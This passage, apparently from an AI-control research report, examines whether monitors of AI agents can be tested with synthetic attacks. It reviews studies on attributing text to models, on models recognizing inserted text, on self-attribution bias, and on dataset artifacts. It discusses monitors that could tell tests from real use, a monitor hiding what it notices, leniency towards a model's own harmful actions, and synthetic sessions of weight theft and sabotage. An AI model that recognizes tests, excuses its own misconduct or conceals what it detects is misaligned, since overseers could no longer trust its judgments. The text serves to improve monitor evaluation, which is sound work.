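| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 62% | 0.24 | 55% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.19 |
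| Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled 4B model | 74% | 0.49 | 66% | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and a distilled 2B model | 77% | 0.54 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and a distilled 8B model | 99.7% | 0.99 | 83% | 0.66 |

In the Llama comparisons, the distilled model was easier to tell from its teacher than the 8B model was from the 70B one, even though distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The relation between two models is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how similarly they write, and a red team would have to measure the similarity for its own generator.

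Modarres and colleagues also lightly fine-tuned two base models on mathematics problems, varying the strength of the fine-tuning. On average, classifiers told the fine-tuned versions from the originals with about 59% accuracy for the Llama model and 69% for the Qwen model. Versions with neighbouring strengths were nearly indistinguishable for Llama, at about 52%, and slightly easier to tell apart for Qwen, at about 56%. A policy model lightly fine-tuned to write attacks would thus be hard to recognize from one response.

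A difference that is small in each text can still become detectable across a batch. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether most samples in a set of code come from a particular model. Developers could apply the same idea to a full set of synthetic attacks. If they can read the policy model's next-token probabilities, they can also test single passages without training a classifier, as *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does. That paper also found that models from the same family are harder to tell apart.

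### From trained classifiers to monitors

These results don't show that a monitor recognizes a generator's style. The classifiers were given labelled samples from every candidate model, but a monitor usually receives only a transcript and an instruction to score it, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

Models without such training have done poorly at attribution in the tests so far. Orel and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B which of 12 sources (11 model families or a person) had produced a piece of code. Their F1 scores were between 0.054 and 0.055, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.054). The best trained classifier reached 0.33. Gemini did better when asked only whether a person or a machine had written the code, scoring up to 0.62, higher than any of the trained detectors. It could therefore recognize machine-written code to some extent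 but could not tell the model families apart. Both models are now more than a year old, so a current monitor might do better.

Newer models also failed in Barkhordar and Thapa's *Style, Not Self* (2026), which tested current commercial models on solutions to programming exercises. The models did little better than chance at judging whether a single solution was their own. When asked which of two solutions a named model had written, they did well on some pairs and consistently chose the wrong one on others. Removing comments, explanatory notes, type labels and local names brought ten of the twelve retested results to chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code still contained information about its author that the models did not use.

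A model that consistently names the wrong author has still responded to some real difference between the texts. A monitor's score can change in the same way, without the monitor identifying the author, if it treats one style as more suspicious or more like a test than another. The judges in *EvalDetectBench* did something similar when they rated sessions by some companies' models as more like real use than sessions by others. If a model is poor at naming authors when asked, that is therefore weak evidence that authorship has no effect on a monitor's scores.

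If one generator wrote all the attacks and the policy model wrote the harmless sessions, the attack and harmless labels used in training can also serve as the authorship labels that a monitor otherwise lacks. Modarres and colleagues' classifiers reached 81% accuracy with only about 640 training responses per model, so a few hundred attacks could be enough for the monitor to learn the generator's writing patterns.

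Classifiers also have trouble attributing text from models that were not in their training data. When Sun and colleagues left out Grok-2, their classifier could only choose among the other models, and it assigned 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT. A monitor trained on older models may misattribute a new policy model's output in the same way. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tested this with agents that use a web browser. Its classifier identified known models from their actions at about ten times the chance rate, but its ability to recognize that a model was unknown varied widely. The model it identified best when trained on it was also one it failed to recognize as unknown when that model was left out, doing worse than chance on three of four data sets.

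### How much of a transcript has a style

Unlike chat responses, which are nearly all prose by a single author, a coding agent's transcript is mostly code, commands and tool results, and no model writes the tool results. The agent also has less freedom in what it writes than it would in an essay. When Modarres and colleagues trained a detector on other prompts and tested it on five kinds of task, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% for rewriting a supplied passage and 39% for combining supplied notes. Editing a configuration file is at least as constrained as the last two tasks, because the edit has to fit the file's existing names, format and rules.

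Some models were still recognizable. The classifier identified Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of the rewriting tasks and all of the note-combining ones, but GPT-4.1 in only 12.5% and 15%, so the average for constrained tasks may not apply to a particular generator. Developers can look for weaker fingerprints by having several models do the same tasks and comparing only what differs between their answers. This raised accuracy to 49% for rewriting and 53% for combining notes. A monitor in ordinary use can't make this comparison because it has only one model's answer.

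AI coding agents leave recognizable patterns in their pull requests. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 33,580 pull requests by five agents, including OpenAI Codex, Devin and Claude Code. A classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, using 41 features of the commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change), the structure of the request and the code. Codex was most recognizable by how it laid out commit messages over several lines.

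*AgenTag* analysed the same pull requests and found that the agents could be identified mainly from the material around the code, and that the changed lines of code added almost nothing. The surrounding material also reflects the agent software, which may prescribe a format for messages, so these results probably overstate how much the underlying models differ. They also suggest that a generator working inside the policy model's own agent software would produce some of the same patterns as that model.

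In the storage example, the risk depends on how much the generator wrote. If it wrote the whole session, the monitor can examine the plans, messages, commit notes and closing report, which may well contain a clear fingerprint. If the red team only added one access rule to a real session, the generator wrote just two lines in a fixed format. Under the harshest of Modarres and colleagues' alterations, attributing 50-word texts to one of eight models was only 22% to 27% accurate, and two lines of configuration contain less text than that. The report's failure to mention the rule leaves no text to attribute.

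A short insertion could still stand out, however, because the rest of the session is a long sample of the policy model's own writing. A monitor could notice that a comment or message doesn't match that sample without any prior knowledge of either model. The classifiers described here judged each text by itself, so their accuracy doesn't measure how easily a monitor would notice such a mismatch.

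## Whether a model can tell its own text from inserted text

A monitor that is the policy model itself, or a close relative, has another way to recognize a synthetic attack, because it can compare the text with what it would have written. Such monitors are common. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents already review their own pull requests and that tool-using assistants judge whether their own proposed actions are safe.

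An attack written by a red team or another model is off-policy text for such a monitor. A genuine attack by the policy model is on-policy, and the monitor might have written it almost word for word. If the monitor could reliably recognize its own text, it could separate genuine attacks from synthetic ones without knowing anything about the generator.

Most experiments on this ability use a prefill, which is text that researchers insert into a model's turn as if the model had written it. A monitor more often receives the whole transcript as a document in the user's message, so some of the results don't apply to monitors.

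### Mixed results from 2024 and 2025

Early tests of self-recognition gave mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, summarizes three from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models to some extent, and became very good at it with further training. Models that were better at recognizing their own answers also preferred them more strongly. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked whichever answer seemed best to them. Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance and others did not.

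*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a later experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery, in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognized its own text in several tasks but the base version did poorly. They also found a direction in the chat model's activations that they could use to make it claim or deny having written a text.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports more negative results. It asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below 90%, which a model could reach by always answering no. They rarely claimed any text as their own, and when asked which of the ten models had written it, they did about as well as random guessing. Barkhordar and Thapa's tests on programming exercises gave similar results for newer models. But all these tests rely on a model's answers, and a model may process its own text differently from other text even if its answers don't reflect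 the difference.

### Less uncertainty about its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in how uncertain a model is about each next token. They measured the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model is 90% sure that the next word in a report is "rules" and gives the other 10% to "rows", the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it considers the two equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. The likelihood score that detectors use depends on the word that actually follows, but entropy depends only on the model's uncertainty beforehand.

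Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. Those texts differ in much more than authorship, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model had a lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This rules out the explanation that one model's answers are more predictable for all the models. The base version of Llama showed no such gap.

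The entropy difference grew with model size, from essentially none at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion. A difference of 0.4 nats is equivalent to choosing among roughly 50% more options at each step, if all options are equally likely. These figures are averages over many tokens, and the experiment did not measure how often entropy would identify the author of a single answer.

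Asvin G. and Lindsey compared four versions of the open model OLMo-3 32B from successive stages of training to find out when the effect appears.

- The base model showed no gap between its own text and other models' text.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, entropy was lower on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere it was higher.
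- After direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, entropy was lower on its own text everywhere, including in the user's turn.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap further.

The third stage matters most for monitors because it extends the effect to text in the user's turn, where a monitor normally receives a transcript. Surprisingly, the effect appeared before reinforcement learning, even though the two earlier stages don't train a model on text it is generating at the time. Asvin G. and Lindsey have no complete explanation for this.

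They did find part of the mechanism. The surprise of a token, S, is −log p for the token that actually appears. They added single tokens to fixed contexts and measured how much the entropy of the next prediction, H′, differed from the previous one. The relative change was roughly

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Because the constant a is positive, the model becomes less certain about what follows when a token is more surprising than it expected. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat answer, where the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Text by another author contains more surprises, which keep pushing up the model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. Entropy also rose when the researchers shifted the model's internal activations towards those associated with high surprise, which is good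 evidence that surprise causes the increase and doesn't just correlate with it.

Entropy also depended on which character the model was playing, not only on who wrote the text. When the researchers had Llama write as one character, such as a pirate, and read as another, entropy was higher than when the characters matched. It was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the ordinary assistant. A policy model instructed to play an attacker might therefore produce text that is slightly unfamiliar to a copy of itself without those instructions.

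Text that a model wrote itself can still be off-policy when it is moved to a different context. When a chat model is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it tends to settle on one food before it writes anything. The researchers took the opening "Haggis is" from Llama's answer to a question about haggis and inserted it into an answer to the open question. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same opening followed the question about haggis, as it was in all eight subjects they tried. A passage that a red team copies from one of the policy model's real sessions into another may therefore still leave a detectable mismatch.

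### Reporting an insertion uses a different mechanism

Llama 3.1 70B could also report whether its answer had begun with inserted text, but it did not use surprise to do so. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it that researchers had written the start of half its answers, and asked after each answer whether this was one of them. They then interfered with the intermediate calculations that a language model stores for every token it reads and uses when it writes later tokens.

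In one case, the model had freely chosen a food and correctly reported no insertion. The researchers then replaced the stored calculations for the user's question with those for "Describe haggis". The answer stayed the same, but the model now reported that someone had inserted the answer's opening. The replacement had this effect in all eight subjects for at least one timing.

Conversely, matching the stored question to the inserted text made the model much less likely to report an insertion. In five subjects where it had reliably noticed an inserted opening, its probability of reporting one fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model had apparently been comparing the text with an intention it formed while reading the question. Lindsey had earlier proposed this kind of check to explain self-recognition.

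The replacement changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the model had finished answering. This suggests that the model compares text with its intention only when it has to give a verdict. To test whether surprise was involved, the researchers split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the model's internal representations of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest changed it as much as the full replacement had.

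A model can therefore process foreign text differently and still fail to identify it when asked, which may be why the earlier tests found so little. A monitor that reads a user's request inside a transcript might form a similar intention and compare the agent's work with it, but this experiment, which used an old model and simple questions, didn't test that. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that an agent's session constantly alternates between the model's own text and tool results, and they don't know how either kind of recognition works there.

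### Catching inserted text when asked

Newer models do better than the early tests suggest. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) define prefill awareness as the ability to distinguish text that a model produced in the current conversation from text that someone inserted or changed. They asked eight models trivial questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other answer, either as the start of the model's reasoning, as about the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Finally, they asked the model whether all the text in its turns was its own.

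The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 responded. "Followed" means that its final answer agreed with the insertion.

| Inserted text | Flagged as inserted | Flagged but followed | Not flagged and not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own untouched text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions flagged and the share of untouched text left unflagged, was between 55% and 68%, where 50% is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more, including 89% of the reasoning insertions, but it also flagged untouched text a few times. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged almost nothing.

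Each model had written its own insertions on request, which made the test harder in one respect. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase them, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged them rose by a factor of 4.7, which would raise a 10% chance of detection to about 34%. Rephrasing had a similar or larger effect on the other two Claude models and no effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

Accuracy also depended on the prompt. Opus 4.5 did better on every kind of insertion when it could reason before answering or was given a list of signs to look for, and worse when the question did not mention tampering. With the most effective prompting, it caught 95% of the reasoning insertions, but that figure probably overstates its sensitivity to writing style. For 97% of the reasoning insertions it caught, its explanation cited an odd structure, mainly a visible tag around the reasoning, a tag the model seldom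 writes in reply to casual questions. For the other two kinds, it most often cited a voice unlike its own.

Noticing an insertion and refusing to follow it were largely separate. Style strongly affected whether Claude models flagged the text, while content mainly determined whether they followed it. The odds that Opus 4.5 departed from an insertion were about 32 times higher when the inserted text argued against the model's usual preference than when it argued for that preference. Once the researchers accounted for which side the text argued, rephrasing by another model barely affected whether the models followed it.

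Attacks involve more serious content than a choice of games, so Wang and colleagues also tried 331 questions about ethics and topics such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 departed from 87% of the reasoning insertions, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at identifying them fell from 67% to 53%. In its continuation, it hardly ever said that the text was not its own. Instead, it either treated the question as leading or described the inserted answer as its own mistake.

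### Recognition in longer transcripts

Wang and colleagues came closest to using a monitor test set. They took 500 synthetic attacks from one of the two pipelines built by Storf and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these attacks as sessions in which an agent steals model weights, sabotages research or accesses data without permission. The researchers cut each session near the end, put the earlier turns into another model's history, and let that model continue. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own.

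This result lacks the control needed to show self-recognition. Wang and colleagues had no sessions in which Opus 4.5 had misbehaved as seriously by itself, so they could not tell how often it would disown those too. A model might answer "not me" to any serious misconduct. In the questions about ethics and power, objectionable content didn't make Opus 4.5 more likely to disown an insertion, which gives some reason to doubt that explanation, but those passages were short and had no victims. To interpret the 88%, a red team would need a collection of genuine attacks, which it also lacks for testing monitors.

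Controls are easy to get for harmless work. Six models completed coding tasks and held simulated conversations, and each was then asked whether a session was its own. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the four most recent models on the coding sessions, under four wordings of the question.

| Model | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
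| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |

No wording of the question suited every model. Results also varied with the kind of session. On ordinary chats with the basic question, GPT-5.2 reached 74% and Opus 4.5 reached 52%. The researchers left out comparisons between Claude models because they considered their texts nearly identical, so these figures don't measure whether a Claude monitor could tell its own text from another Claude model's.

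Some of what looked like self-recognition had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a session as their own if the task had been solved. In one case, Gemini claimed successful work by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thought process. Hidden formatting tags also changed Opus 4.5's answers.

Another experiment is closer to the task of a monitor that has to notice a change of author mid-session. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with text by another model. They asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the rest. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and several older GPT models did worse than chance. The tested models had not written the original turns, so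 the experiment measures how well they detect a mismatch, not whether they recognize their own text.

Which model had written the replacement made little difference, so the best models seem to compare the turn with its surroundings, without needing to know the new author's habits. In one example, the surrounding messages were short and casual, and the replacement was a formal answer with a list of resources. A coding agent's attack would usually leave less contrast, especially if the red team changed only a line or two. The same models were poor at identifying which sentences had been inserted. Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of only 0.12, although in most cases the whole turn was new.

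### An ability that models rarely use

Models almost never mentioned a replacement unless asked. Wang and colleagues had the same 14 models continue the conversations, and fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. One conversation about a Holocaust denier contained an assistant turn about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about that turn, but when told to continue the conversation, it carried on with the original subject without mentioning the interruption.

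A model might not mention inserted text for several reasons. It may not check for insertions unless the question prompts it to, as the experiments on Llama suggest. It may notice an insertion but consider it irrelevant to the task, or it may have a reason to conceal it. Counting how often models mention insertions spontaneously cannot show which explanation is correct.

A model's ability to recognize inserted text doesn't show that recognition changes what the model does. In a small test of this, rephrasing the insertions made Claude models much more likely to identify them but hardly changed whether the models followed them. This is mild evidence that recognition need not affect behaviour. But the stakes were trivial, and the models had nothing to gain from acting on what they noticed, whereas a monitor with its own aims might have something to gain.

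As with any other artifact, such a monitor could miss genuine attacks and still pass its tests only if it recognized nearly all the synthetic ones. In the basic test, Opus 4.5 flagged at most 35% of insertions, far below the roughly 95% required. So far, rates that high have come from reasoning insertions with a visible tag, sessions without controls, or absurd changes of style such as pirate dialect. They have also come from models that were explicitly asked about insertion, which an ordinary monitor is not.

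The newest models in these experiments are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Results for later models would be more useful, since self-recognition increased with size in the older ones. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. That concerns whether a model follows inserted text, which Wang and colleagues found to be largely separate from recognizing it. Sonnet 5 also remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so such remarks can become more common while resistance to inserted text falls.

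### Leniency towards a model's own work

A test can overrate a monitor even if the monitor never identifies the input as a possible test. Khullar and colleagues call the cause self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They had models rate the same code or action in three formats. In the baseline, the code or action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other two, it appeared in the model's own turn, either an earlier turn or the same turn as the rating.

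In one experiment, models rated whether patches to real software were correct, and the software's own tests determined which patches worked. The table shows how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones.

| Format | Off-policy patches | Monitor's own patches |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turn | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.99 | 0.89 |

These are AUROCs, so the monitor misorders about 1 in 100 pairs of patches at 0.99 and about 11 in 100 at 0.89. Khullar and colleagues attribute the figures to Claude Sonnet 4. But according to the caption of the corresponding plot, the result for the monitor's own patches comes from GPT-5 rating its own code, and the off-policy result comes from Sonnet 4 rating the same code. If the caption is right, part of the gap could come from differences between the two monitors.

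The bias raised ratings of failing patches more than ratings of working ones, which made the two groups harder to separate. In a test with code that contained security flaws, one setting made approval five times as likely. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

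Developers could easily miss this. They normally test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources, and on those the monitor in the table scores 0.99 in every format. In use, it judges its own work and scores 0.89, so a threshold chosen on the test set would let through more bad patches than the developers expected. The test score is too high because the test contains off-policy text and real use does not. The monitor hasn't recognized the test and isn't failing deliberately.

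Some form of self-recognition may still be involved. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code changed its average rating by less than about half a point out of 10, but it rated code that it had actually just written much more leniently. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way. Models may do this through the lower entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured, but no experiment has connected that entropy to self-recognition. The bias also appeared in some tests with off-policy actions, particularly in simulated computer use, so recognition can't explain all of it.

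Monitors that don't have to share a conversation with the agent can avoid the problem by reviewing patches in a new conversation. When the monitor received its own patches this way, the AUROC was 0.99 again. Some developers may prefer a follow-up question in the same session, which takes less computation because the model can reuse calculations it has already made. They would have to test the monitor on work that the same model has just done, because attacks from any other source would hide the problem.

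## Traces left by the production process

Even if a red team has the policy model itself write every attack, the transcripts can still be recognizable as synthetic, because the software and models that assemble them leave their own traces. Suppose a model simulates the tools in the storage example. It might give the agent a suspiciously convenient tool that opens any folder to any outside account in one step. A search might return exactly the three files that matter, with no warnings or stray results. The outside account's number might be 123456789012. After the agent merges four duplicate rules in a file of 212 rules, the next listing might still show 212.

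Inserting the attack into a recorded session avoids most of this but can leave inconsistencies between the inserted and original parts. For example, if the agent displayed all its changes near the end of the original session, that display won't include the new access rule, because the tool ran before the rule was inserted.

### What judges notice in simulated sessions

Souly and colleagues saw several of these flaws in audits run with the open-source version of Petri. Without enough guidance, the model running the audit could invent convenient tools, return obviously fake tool results or play an unconvincing user.

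Kissane and colleagues examined which tells a judge mentioned when it correctly identified an audit. They used one seed instruction, about reward hacking during a debugging task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. After skimming the judge's reasoning, they chose four tells and had another judge model flag each mention of them. The tells were a "too clean" transcript, unrealistic user behavior, seemingly artificial pressure on the agent, and inconsistent tool results.

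When the auditor could work from real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often. It also flagged the user's behaviour and artificial pressure less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

A judge's stated reasons may not be the ones that decided its answer. The count also covers only audits that the judge identified correctly, so it doesn't show how often the judge would make the same complaints about real sessions.

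Some tells exist only because of what the audits are compared with. In another test, Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one audit among many real chatbot conversations, and the judge mentioned that the audit was much longer than the rest. The difference arose because most conversations in that collection were short; tests are not generally longer than real use. This was one reason the researchers abandoned the method.

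### Tags that the viewer did not show

People who check transcripts by eye can miss a trace. Wang and colleagues found one in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, while testing whether models could tell who had written a session. When GPT-5.2 wrote a session, Inspect saved the ID that OpenAI's server had given each message. When the researchers reloaded the session and sent it to another model, Inspect could append that ID, in encoded form, to each message inside a tag named "content-internal". The tag appeared in the raw request to the model but not in Inspect's viewer.

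Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag when it explained its answer. In one case, it correctly said that a session was not its own and gave as one reason, "I would not insert hidden tracking data into my responses to users."

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the tags by giving sessions with and without them to Opus 4.5. They recorded the model's attribution rate, which is how often it gave one of the two possible answers. Removing the tags lowered this rate from 34% to 10% on about 100 chat sessions, raised it from 43% to 51% on 47 coding sessions, and lowered it from 20% to 18% on a third set of about 435 sessions. Only the change on the chat sessions is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

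The tag is unrelated to writing style. If a red team generated its attacks with GPT-5.2 and took its harmless sessions from another model, the same fault could put the tag on every attack, and nobody reading the transcripts in the viewer would know.

### Network attacks with telltale packet values

Computer security researchers had the same problem with a data set from 1999. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a test of programs that detect attacks on computer networks, and eight research groups took part. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network of a small government site. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

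*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) found that seven kinds of attack had time-to-live values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in the training traffic. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that limits how long it can circulate. The values differed probably because the laboratory had generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. An earlier paper, *PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001), had reported a detector that caught 72 of 201 attacks with ten false alarms a day. Mahoney and Chan later realized that it had caught many of them through this counter.

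To show how serious the problem was, they built a detector that should not have worked. It examined one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if the byte had a value that had never occurred in training. They then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server and ran the detector again.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught (of 177) | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks caught | False alarms |
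|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best version caught 45% of the attacks, while the top four systems in the original test had caught between 40% and 55%.

Much of the problem was that the harmless traffic was too clean. Its connections came from 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. It contained 5 descriptions of web browsers and similar programs, compared with 807, and none of the misspelled or malformed requests that real programs send. Almost anything unfamiliar was therefore an attack. Mahoney and Chan thought the laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly, so better attacks would not have fixed the test. A monitor's test can have the same flaw if its harmless sessions are tidier than real ones.

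Mixing real traffic into the simulated traffic removed many of the artifacts. One of the more serious detectors caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic, and the share of detections with a plausible explanation rose from 56% to 83%. But the number of detections with a plausible explanation fell from 49 to 25, so artifacts don't explain the whole drop in detections. Mixing also couldn't correct every field. For example, all the real traffic went to one server, so it added almost no variety in destination addresses.

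Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, described the data as widely used even though its artifacts were known. A lack of alternatives probably contributed, since as of 2003 the public collections of real traffic had been stripped of message contents to protect privacy.

### Guessing the answer from half the input

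Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build large data sets for this task, researchers paid online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for a given premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than chance. It was right 67.0% of the time on the SNLI data set, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always giving the most common answer scores about 35%.

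The workers often took shortcuts, such as using "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction, or replacing "dog" with "animal" to write an implied sentence. Some cues may have come from the instructions, which gave a sentence about animals being outdoors as an example of an implied sentence. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of implied sentences. Words from a generator's instructions can leak into attacks in a similar way.

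Models that read both sentences also benefited from these cues. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels, because deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for those.

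Later researchers often left the data as it was and changed how models learned from it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) adds a classifier that guesses the label from the hypothesis, and trains the main model to represent hypotheses so that the guess is harder. *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that more varied writing, filtering or several rounds of annotation would take more time and money and, like the earlier paper, explores changes to training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. Turning this correction off lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, but SNLI's test set has the same artifacts as its training data, so it can't show much of the benefit.

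Having models write the hypotheses did not remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in data sets written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests the models produce similar cues. If attack generators do too, testing a monitor on a second generator's attacks might not expose a shortcut it learned from the first generator's attacks.

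### Filtering against a classifier

Adversarial filtering is meant to remove such cues automatically. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it to build *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right answer came from a real caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question.

The filter repeatedly split the questions at random into two parts and trained a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the other part, it replaced wrong endings that were easy for the classifier to detect with ones that the classifier was more likely to mistake for real. The classifier combined four small models that relied on stylistic features such as length, word choice and predictability. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Filtering against only the model that used length and predictability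 had not been enough, because the other three could still detect machine-written endings from other cues.

People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models at the time answered fewer than 60% correctly. Then BERT, a stronger language model, scored 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why BERT scored so high by training and testing it on altered versions of the questions.

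| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole question | 86.7% |
| The four endings without the context | 74.8% |
| The endings without the context, words shuffled | 60.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written endings, including by cues that the four small models had missed.

Zellers and colleagues then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With endings from the original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because a filter can only choose among the endings the generator writes. With endings from GPT, a better generator, accuracy fell below 30%. They built the new test, HellaSwag, from GPT's endings and had people remove any "wrong" endings that were plausible. BERT scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%. The researchers concluded that developers would have to keep rebuilding such tests as models improved.

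This is direct evidence that removing the cues one detector finds doesn't remove the cues a stronger detector will find. Some attack pipelines already use a similar loop. In the pipeline that supplied transcripts to Wang and colleagues, the generator revised each transcript until Claude Sonnet 4 rated it realistic enough, but a newer monitor might still find signs that the transcripts are synthetic.

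Filtering is probably harder for attack transcripts than it was for video captions. In one part of HellaSwag, BERT's accuracy after filtering rose with the length of the ending, from about 35% for one sentence to about 40% for two and 50% for three, and an agent's session is far longer than that.

SWAG also had real endings to compare the generated ones with, but red teams have hardly any genuine attacks. If they instead filtered synthetic attacks by comparing them with harmless sessions, the filter would favour attacks that look harmless, including failed ones.

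### Checking the pipeline

Developers can check for production traces without any genuine attacks. The most useful step is to put harmless sessions through the same pipeline as the attacks. In the storage example, the generator would insert an ordinary access rule into some real sessions and a harmful one into others, using the same software to edit, save and reload both. Traces of insertion would then appear in both groups, so a monitor could no longer use them to identify which sessions contain attacks.

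Comparing the monitor's flag rates on the harmlessly edited sessions and on untouched ones shows how much the traces themselves affect it. If it flags 3% of untouched sessions and 15% of harmlessly edited ones, something about the editing is causing the extra flags and may also account for part of the catch rate on attacks. Developers can also train a classifier to separate the two groups. If it does better than chance, the pipeline leaves traces, since neither group contains harm that could explain the result. Traces matter even if they are balanced between attacks and harmless sessions, because a monitor could still use them to recognize both as tests.

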